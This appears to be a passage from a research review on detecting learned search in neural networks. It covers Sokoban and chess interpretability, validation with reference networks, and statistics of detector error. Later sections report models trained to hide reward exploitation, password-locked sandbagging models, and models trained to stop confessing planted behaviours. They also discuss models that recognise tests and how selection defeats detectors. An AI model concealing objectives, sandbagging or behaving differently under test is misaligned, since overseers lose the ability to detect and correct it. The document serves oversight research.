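3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along a piece of route until it disappears.
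4. Where a box could go in two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

The third step resembles dead-end filling, which solves mazes without comparing routes. The fourth step is much stronger evidence of search. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

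They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, expecting this to stabilise longer routes. The altered agent solved a level 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on levels 10 squares wide. They probably would not have predicted this if they had misunderstood what those weights do.

The least convincing sign of search is the evaluation. The number that marks a square as part of a route also serves as the route's score, so the option and its evaluation aren't clearly separate. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a value function, an estimate of future reward, but the numbers don't fall as a route gets longer, even though the agent loses 0.1 reward with every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

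This is closer to a race than to a comparison of predicted results. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless answer "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Their agent is the best candidate among the cases here, because it generates alternatives, favours one by a learned criterion, and acts on it. It still may not meet a strict reading of the 2019 definition, which requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The account of the network is also incomplete, since 21 of the channels have no known role, though the main parts reappeared in four other training runs.

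### One line of play or several

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Its developers train the network to predict which moves the search will favour. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network with the tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and picks a move in a single pass, so a researcher can't simply give it more time per move. Even so, it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

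To find positions where look-ahead would matter, they selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each has one winning move, followed by a known best reply and a known third move. They then altered the board slightly, for example by adding a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but not the weaker version's. They copied activations, one square at a time, from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original.

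The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A drop of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. It is one of 4,096 entries in an attention head, a component that passes information between squares. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with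 random parameters.

Together these results are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose the current one. As Jenner and colleagues say, the results aren't evidence that the network compares alternatives, because the study examined only the best line of play. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

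*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to board states up to seven moves ahead. It found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves, and that how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. This adds some evidence that the network represents options, but to be searching, it would also have to evaluate those sequences and choose a move based on the results.

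### When look-ahead loses

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the last step can fail. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's final output calculation to its intermediate layers to find which answer each would give. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 that met much the same criteria as the solved ones.

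The look-ahead was still there. Patching the third move's square still mattered in the same layers, and the single attention entry still mattered too. In one puzzle, removing that entry reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network contained information about the winning line, but something else outweighed it.

That seems to have been a preference for safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, which suggests that the preference for safe play sometimes helped.

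Leela has a second output that estimates who will win. The researchers applied it to the positions after the correct move and after the network's chosen move. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the correct move higher. The network's choice in those puzzles therefore conflicted with an evaluation that the same parameters could produce. The two values came from separate runs on the later positions, so the result doesn't show that the network had calculated both when it chose.

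A detector could correctly find the look-ahead and still mislead someone about the network's behaviour. Someone who inferred the network's objective from the lines it looks ahead along would miss the caution that decides these positions. Barnett argues against making search the target because of the same problem.

Chess also provides an apparent counterexample to the need for search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes work by Ruoss and colleagues in which a Transformer reached grandmaster strength without search, by learning to approximate a program that does search. The title of one account, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), suggests that this is amortised optimisation, with the other program doing the searching.

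"Without search" here means only that there is no tree search around the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that this network is similar to Leela's in architecture and strength, so it may also look ahead internally. Strong play is therefore not evidence for or against internal search. Neither is a training target that came from search, since a network could match that target with heuristics, learned search or some of each.

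### Fitting predictors and following rules

The 2023 work on mesa-optimisation in Transformers concerns a different kind of computation, in which a network appears to use gradient descent to fit a prediction model to its input. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish this from what their Sokoban agent does, because fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues also consider it quite distinct from look-ahead, and note that many studies of in-context learning examine behaviour more than mechanism.

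Gradient descent revises one estimate instead of choosing among several options. It still has something like an evaluation, because the error on the examples determines the next revision. But a probe that finds better predictions in deeper layers doesn't show that the network calculates this error, since other methods also refine an answer gradually.

An intervention can separate two explanations that a probe cannot. Suppose the correct weight is 2 and a network's estimate starts at 0. If the network runs gradient descent on (w − 2)² with a step size of 0.25, it closes half the remaining gap at each step, so a probe would read 1, 1.5 and 1.75. A second network might calculate the answer at once with a formula, then add 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to its output in successive layers. The probe would give the same readings for both. But if a researcher resets the estimate to 0 after the second step, the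 first network moves it to 1 and the second moves it only to 0.25.

Sandmann and colleagues cite a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general procedure. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks with the same kind of layered structure as Transformers tend to add up the results of many shallow calculations. Correct answers to a task with a well-known algorithm are therefore poor evidence that the network has learned that algorithm.

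Networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello are also hard to interpret as evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues describe studies in which such networks learned to keep track of the current board. This is a real internal model, and a planner would need one, but it includes options to search over only if the network also uses it to represent positions that could follow.

Even Leela's network appears to mix rules with look-ahead. In one puzzle whose solution begins with a knight sacrifice, Sandmann and colleagues found that the early layers favoured captures, a later one favoured a check, and another favoured a quiet rook move. The sacrifice became the top choice only at the end. This looks more like several influences adding up, one of which involves future moves, than like one algorithm running from start to finish.

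### Search in written reasoning

Internal checks are easier in the board-game networks than in most language models. Both networks store information about a square at a matching place in their activations, so researchers know where to look for a future move, but text has no such layout to guide them. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that published explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, rely on the effects of interventions and apply only to the prompts studied. An explanation based on the weights would apply to every input.

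An explanation of the model's computation on a single prompt could still be useful here, because the aim is to detect search in one computation at a time. If it showed the model evaluating options and choosing one, it would establish that the model searched on that prompt, but not how often it does so. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

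Reasoning models offer another source of evidence because they write out intermediate steps before answering. Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent abandons a bad route with the self-correction in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. If the written steps compare options, the whole loop of forward passes can count as search, even if no single pass does.

The fourth sign is easier to test in text than in activations, because a researcher can edit the words. Suppose a model writes that route A takes 12 minutes and route B takes 15, and then chooses A. The researcher changes 12 to 20, deletes everything after the comparison, and lets the model continue. If it now chooses B, and editing an irrelevant detail doesn't change its choice in the same way, the choice depends on the written evaluation. If it still chooses A, it may have settled on A before writing anything, or it may have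 noticed that 20 was wrong.

A model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation. A model could list alternatives after its answer is fixed, or compare several internally and write down only the winner. It could also write a sensible evaluation and ignore it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the block-measuring task. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the middle layers contained a correct answer but the output did not, either because the prompt included false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. These cases show that such mismatches can occur, but not how often written reasoning misrepresents a search.

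Training may also move search out of the text. Sandmann and colleagues describe a view of reasoning models in which the model guides a search over possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning then distils the successful chains back into the model. A model that once wrote out six approaches might later go straight to a good one. The text alone would not show whether the model now searched internally or had learned a rule that made search unnecessary.

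### Grading the evidence

The grades below apply to the evidence described here, not to what each network might be doing. "Not shown" means the evidence doesn't establish that the sign is present, though it may be.

| Case | Options | Evaluation | Choice depends on evaluation | Behaviour changes as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC agent in Sokoban | Yes, competing routes | Partly, since a route's strength doubles as its score | Yes, if strength counts as the score | Yes, for routes and for the competition between them |
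| Leela's network without tree search | Some evidence of several lines | Not shown within a single pass | Not shown, and other preferences can override look-ahead | Yes, for one future line |
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess network | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Transformers that fit predictors in context | No, one estimate that improves | Possibly, as the error on the examples | Not shown by probes | Not shown by probes |
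| Language models doing arithmetic | No, a collection of heuristics | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown for search |
| Othello networks | No, only the current board | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown for plans |
| Written reasoning | Yes, if the text lists alternatives | Yes, if the text compares them | Only if edits to the comparison change the answer | Testable by editing the text |

The evaluation is the hardest sign to establish and matters most for finding a mesa-objective. Researchers looking for future moves know what those moves are, because the network eventually makes them or a chess puzzle supplies them, but nobody has a matching list of the scores a network gives its options. In the Sokoban agent, a probe for the value of a plan found nothing in 2024, and researchers found a plausible candidate only when they traced the weights a year later. A failed probe, like a successful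 one, is therefore weak evidence about whether a network searches.

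## Validating the measure against systems whose workings are known

Researchers still disagree about whether the Sokoban and chess networks search, so they can't validate a new measure against those networks. Testing whether a score tracks learned search requires reference systems, which are networks whose algorithms researchers know independently of the score. It also requires a validation method, such as the one psychologists developed in the 1950s for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly.

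### Construct validity

An employer can check an aptitude test against how well people later do the job. An anxiety test cannot be checked this way, because no other measurement counts as the true amount of anxiety. For such cases, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposes investigating construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named after. A construct is the attribute behind the scores. To investigate construct validity, testers write down a theory that connects the construct to things they can observe, and then check the theory's predictions.

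"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an example in which scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores have almost no relation to social class, career aims or values, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. A measure of search has to pass the same kind of check, so its score shouldn't rise just because a network is larger, has trained for longer or performs better.

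The table adapts four kinds of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl discuss.

| Kind of evidence | Example from psychology | Equivalent for a measure of learned search |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups | Church members and non-churchgoers score differently on a scale of attitudes to the church | Networks that search score higher than networks that don't |
| Intervention | Brain operations disrupt performance on a maze test but not on verbal tests | Disabling the search lowers the score, and similar damage elsewhere doesn't |
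| Observing the process | Students' errors on a maths test show that many misread the questions | Tracing the computation shows what produced a high score |
| Analysing the scoring | A proof that "empathy" scores partly reflect how a judge sees people in general | A proof that networks with equal loss get equal scores |

The last row needs no experiment, and it already rules out measures that depend only on loss or behaviour. Experiments are worth running for measures that also use other information, such as local volume.

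A prediction can fail because the measure doesn't track search, because the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or because the experiment tested it poorly. Cronbach and Meehl also require fresh data after any change to the scoring, so a threshold adjusted to fit one set of networks has to work on another. They add that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Local volume could therefore be a valid measure of how precise a solution is without being a valid test for search.

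### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can build a network with a known algorithm, an option psychologists lack because they can't build a person with a known amount of anxiety. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a Transformer. One of the paper's programs sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller, and using that count as the number's new position. The compiler sets every weight by fixed rules, so the network runs the program by construction.

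The same operations should be enough for a very small search. A program could calculate the length of each route in a fixed set, count how many routes are shorter than each one, and choose the route with a count of zero. A network compiled from this program would certainly search, but because it was never trained, it would score zero on any measure based on training steps or training compute. One such network would therefore be enough to show that these measures can miss search completely.

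Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own reserved space. Lindner and colleagues say researchers should treat tests on them as "a minimum bar" for a method, not as full validation.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to fit their variables into less space. Most of the weights stayed fixed, and the loss penalised any difference from the original network's activations. The compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. It seemed to store each target position as a single number instead of using a separate slot for each possible position. So even training designed to preserve the algorithm made the label less certain.

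In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary networks, 86 small Transformers, to follow known programs. Suppose a program measures the left and right routes through a maze and takes the shorter. In one maze, the left route is 4 squares long and the right is 6, so the program goes left. In another maze, the left route is 9 squares long. If someone copies the 9 into the first run, the program compares 9 with 6 and goes right. Training rewards the network for making the same switch when someone copies the corresponding activations. It also penalises the network if its output changes when someone copies activations that have no counterpart in the program. When Gupta and colleagues left out this penalty, other parts of the network affected the answer.

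Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until each passed every test of both kinds on new inputs. The labels are therefore fairly secure, but only for inputs like those used in training. Only the parts that matched the program affected the output when activations were replaced with their averages, but other parts also had an effect when activations were set to zero. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the labels aren't entirely true, though many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

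Testing tools on networks whose workings are known can change how the tools compare. Two circuit-finding methods seemed about equally good in earlier comparisons, which used circuits that researchers had identified by hand, but one was clearly better on the 16 main networks (p ≈ 0.0004). These networks' weights also resemble those of naturally trained networks much more closely than compiled weights do. However, each network is very small and runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks.

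### Networks trained to optimise

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained recurrent networks to act as optimisers. At each step, the network receives the gradient of some loss and outputs a change to a parameter. On each of four tasks, ranging from linear regression to training an image classifier with 82,250 parameters, the network did better than three standard optimisers tuned for that task.

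Maheswaranathan and colleagues then worked out how the networks did it. One mechanism was momentum, in which an optimiser keeps a fraction β of its previous velocity and adds the new gradient. With β = 0.9, a constant gradient of 1 eventually builds up a velocity of 10. Near the state where it settles, a trained network behaves almost like this rule, and the researchers could calculate its β. In some networks, β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value, and performance matched that of the hand-tuned optimiser. The networks also limited the effect of very large gradients and changed their step size over time. But the researchers say they don't fully understand how the mechanisms fit together, and that one of their findings is only a correlation.

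These networks certainly optimise, but it's doubtful that they search. Something outside the network calculates the gradient, and the network outputs a single change without comparing it with others. It doesn't need to store an objective either, because the gradient indicates what to improve. The networks would be good positive examples for Flint's definition, which requires only convergence on a target, but poor ones for learned search. A measure that gave them high scores might be tracking optimisation in a much broader sense than search.

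### Planners and their copies

The most realistic reference systems are made by distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the answers of a program that definitely searches. For example, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict how the chess program Stockfish 16 would rate each move.

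The largest copy solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the copy can't have looked up most of the answers. It was noticeably weaker in full games, rating 412 points below Stockfish in a tournament between programs. The standard rating formula predicts that it would win less than 9% of the points against Stockfish.

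The label "search" fits Stockfish, but "heuristics" could be wrong for the copy, because the copy may look ahead internally. The program around the network also compares moves, by running the network on each legal move and playing the one with the highest predicted value. This process generates options, evaluates them and chooses one, although it looks only one move deep and the developers built it. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name Stockfish's move directly, and these would fit the "heuristics" label better.

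| Reference system | How certain is the label? | How much does it resemble a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Network compiled with Tracr | Exact | Very little, with mostly zero weights and no training |
| InterpBench network | High for familiar inputs | Somewhat in its weights, but it is tiny and runs one algorithm |
| Learned optimiser | Certain that it optimises, doubtful that it searches | Little, as a small recurrent network for one kind of task |
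| Copy of a chess planner | Uncertain, because it may have learned to look ahead | The most of these, as a large Transformer with long training, but it only plays chess |

The more realistic a network is, the less certain we can be about whether it is a mesa-optimiser. Someone who knew exactly how a frontier model worked wouldn't need the detector, so validation has to use several imperfect kinds of reference system and check whether their results agree.

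### Varying pressure and search independently

A set of labelled networks can still give a misleading result. Suppose a team compares simple heuristic networks that trained briefly with planners that trained for a long time, and every planner gets a higher score. The measure might be tracking search, or it might be tracking the length of training. To find out, the team has to test all four combinations of search and training pressure. These scores, in bits, are invented:

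| | Low training pressure | High training pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics only | 38 | 88 |
| Learned search | 40 | 90 |

Raising the pressure from low to high adds 50 bits in each row, while switching from heuristics to search adds 2 bits in each column. A team that had tested only the briefly trained heuristics (38) and the long-trained planner (90) could have set a threshold of 64 and reported perfect accuracy. That threshold classifies only two of the four systems in the full table correctly, which is no better than guessing.

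Cronbach and Meehl suggest that the ideal numerical estimate of construct validity would be the share of the variation in scores that the construct explains. The four scores average 64. Pressure moves each one 25 bits above or below that average and search moves it 1 bit, so the squared effects are:

pressure: 4 × 25² = 2,500

search: 4 × 1² = 4

Search explains 4/2,504 of the variation in scores, or about 0.16%. If the heuristic networks had scored 38 and 40 and the searching ones 88 and 90, search would have explained about 99.84%, and the measure would be a promising detector.

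Each cell needs many networks because scores also vary between training runs. If that variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 bits, a searching network would outscore a heuristic one at the same pressure only 61% of the time. The 2-bit difference would be useful only if the variation were much smaller and the tester knew exactly how much pressure each network had received.

### Why matched pairs are hard to make

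The four-way comparison requires pairs of networks that differ in whether they search but not in training pressure. Distillation doesn't provide such pairs, because it is itself training. The largest chess copy trained for 10 million steps on batches of 4,096 examples, or about 41 billion examples, whereas Stockfish's search is ordinary, untrained code. If the copy scores higher than Stockfish's own small network, its training could be the reason. The comparison is no easier if both the original and the copy are learned planners, since the copy learns from worked answers while the original may have learned from rewards.

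Training the planner for longer to even out the pressure could change its algorithm. In-context learning faded in some Transformers with further training, and the compressed sorting network changed how it stored positions. Researchers would therefore need to recheck the label after every additional run.

In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, AlphaZero's value network solved 82.0% of the puzzles on its own and 95.6% with a tree search of 400 simulations per move. Both systems have the same training and parameters, so any measure computed only from the parameters or the training log must give both the same score. The system with search could score higher on a behavioural measure, but so might a network that had improved in some other way. The search is also built in, so this pair can't show whether a measure detects learned search.

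The InterpBench method is more promising. In mazes without loops, filling in dead ends and comparing complete routes give the same answer. Researchers could train one network to fill in dead ends and another to compare routes, using the same architecture, mazes and number of steps, then repeat this with much longer training. The networks would behave identically, and the researchers would know which ones compared routes.

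One program may be harder to learn than the other, so the same number of training steps could leave its label less secure. This kind of training also acts directly on the network's internals, which ordinary training doesn't, and that might affect the quantities the measure uses. Any successful result would therefore also need to hold for planners that emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning, even though their labels are less certain.

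### How many networks a test needs

Suppose a measure passes the four-way comparison, and a team then tries it on 20 new networks that definitely search. It detects all 20. The measure's sensitivity is the share of all searching networks that it would detect. If this is s, the chance of 20 detections out of 20 is s²⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

s = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

The true sensitivity could therefore be as low as 86%, the one-sided 95% confidence bound. The team would need 59 detections without a miss to rule out a sensitivity below 95%, and 299 to rule out one below 99%. These calculations assume that the networks are independent, but twenty networks trained to follow the same program from different random starting weights might provide little more evidence than one.

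False alarms matter even more if mesa-optimisers are rare. Specificity is the share of non-searching networks that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and that 5% of the networks under test search (nobody knows the real figure). For 1,000 networks, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned search | 45 | 5 | 50 |
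| No learned search | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are true. On a reference set in which half the networks searched, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be true, so a balanced test overstates how reliable its alarms would be in use. The detector is more reliable when it raises no alarm, since an unflagged network's chance of searching falls from 5% to 0.6%.

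Suppose 50 of 1,000 networks perform search (5% prevalence) and the detector still catches 90% of them, or 45. For 90% of its alarms to be true, it could raise only 5 false alarms among the 950 non-searching networks, which is a specificity of about 99.5%. Establishing that specificity with 95% confidence would require testing the detector on nearly 570 independent non-searching networks without a false alarm, but the whole InterpBench collection has only 86 networks.

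### Blind tests

Researchers who already know the right answers can adjust a method until it produces them. Auditing games prevent this by having one team build the models and another investigate them without knowing what they contain. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found the objective.

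*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by adding decoys. The builders gave the investigators five language models. Two were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, and did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The three decoys performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them, and classified only one correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three decoys.

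With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' hidden performance, but sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. Deception probes identified one sandbagging model, but the decoys' behaviour also caused false alarms. In an earlier practice game, where the builders had made little effort to fool them, simple methods had mostly worked.

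Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate error rates. The game's design is still useful for testing a measure of search. A fair test would include decoys with heavy training and no search, because a measure of pressure would be most likely to flag those wrongly. The investigators should also fix their threshold before seeing the models and submit their scores before learning the labels. Taylor and colleagues tried several other methods after the labels were known, and warn that success then isn't strong evidence that a method would have worked during the game.

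AuditBench contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped somewhat on the easiest kind but, on average, made results worse on models given the stronger concealment training.

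A measure that works on one kind of reference system may fail on another with the same label. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour to find, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure how often a method raises false alarms on models without one.

### A planted objective is not planted search

Finding a hidden objective shows what a model favours, but not how it chooses its outputs. One AuditBench behaviour makes a model much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. A simple rule could produce this by adding enthusiasm at each turn, without comparing possible replies. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models may follow a similar rule, giving worse answers when there is no password. The researchers acknowledge that a model that hid its abilities as part of a plan would be different.

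Search can also be present without a hidden objective. A maze network might compare routes to reach the exit, as its developers intended. An investigator looking for a bad objective should find nothing wrong with it, but a detector of learned search should flag it. A tool's success or failure in these games is therefore not evidence of whether it can detect search.

A suitable game would use networks with equal performance and known algorithms, such as the maze pairs trained to follow different programs. Investigators would try to work out which networks compare routes. They could identify each network's objective in a second round, so that a correct answer there couldn't make up for a wrong one about the algorithm.

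### Scale

Even a measure that passed all these tests on small networks might fail on a frontier model, because search, which can account for most of the computation in a network with one algorithm, might be a small part of a language model's computation that runs on a few inputs. Scherlis and Belrose's local volume score for Pythia 31M was about 1.2 billion bits. A learned search that added 1,000 bits (an invented figure) would change that total by less than one part in a million, and the error in the estimate could easily be larger.

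A threshold in bits won't transfer between networks of such different sizes. Researchers could repeat the four-way comparison at several sizes and see whether the gap between searching and non-searching networks grows, shrinks or becomes indistinguishable from noise. A stable gap over a thousandfold increase in size would be encouraging, but applying the result to larger networks would still be extrapolation.

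A failure on small networks is more informative than a success. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods which can't find the right circuits in their simple networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. They are probably right about most measures, but a method that depends on features found only in large networks could be an exception.

### Models that recognise tests

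Language models can often recognise tests, whereas small maze networks cannot. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, with a score above 0.75. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The study measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, but did not examine whether they act on that recognition.

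*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports evidence from inside models. Linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. The paper also cites evidence that evaluation awareness grows with model size. Some models can recognise the kind of test that would include a detector. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests and often understood exactly what they were for.

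A measure that relies on test inputs could miss search in a model that behaves differently under test. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half of all searching models stop searching when they recognise a test. The detector would flag only 10% of that half, the same rate as for non-searching models, so its overall sensitivity would fall to 50%. Experiments on small maze networks would not have revealed this problem.

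Measures based on training logs don't depend on how the model behaves under test, but they have the least connection with search. Local volume is only partly protected from changes in behaviour under test, because its value depends on the inputs that researchers choose. For measures that use inputs, researchers can guard against this problem by comparing scores on obvious tests with scores on records of real use. They could also reproduce the problem in a reference system by training a network to compare routes only when its input lacks a marker that means "test". A measure that can't detect the search in that network, even with access to unmarked inputs, shouldn't be trusted to detect search in a language model.

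### Selection against the measure

A valid measure can stop being valid once developers use it to shape their models. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching. A rise in a pupil's test score after coaching reflects a real improvement if their work at school improves too, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of ability.

The same distinction applies when developers penalise high search scores during training. The score will probably fall, but this might be because the model searches less or because it searches in a way the measure doesn't detect. Distinguishing these requires an independent check, such as tracing the computation.

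The AuditBench models show that a sign of a problem can disappear while the problem remains. At first, many of them admitted to their hidden behaviour when asked. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess, confessions became much rarer, but every model still showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Anyone who measured the problem by confessions would have concluded that this training had mostly fixed it.

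Selection can defeat a measure without any such training. Suppose a detector misses 10% of searching models, and its misses are independent. A developer trains 20 models, all of which search, and plans to release one that the detector clears. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This can happen without the developer intending it, because abandoning training methods that produce high scores and keeping those that produce low ones has the same effect over time. An outsider who sees only the released model and its low score would badly underestimate the risk, so a developer should report how many models it tested as well as the released model's score.

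The error rates from the original validation apply only to models that nobody has trained or selected using the score. Once developers use the score in either way, researchers need new reference systems that have gone through the same penalty or selection and whose labels don't depend on the score. A second measure kept out of development would provide another check, but only until developers began choosing models by it too.
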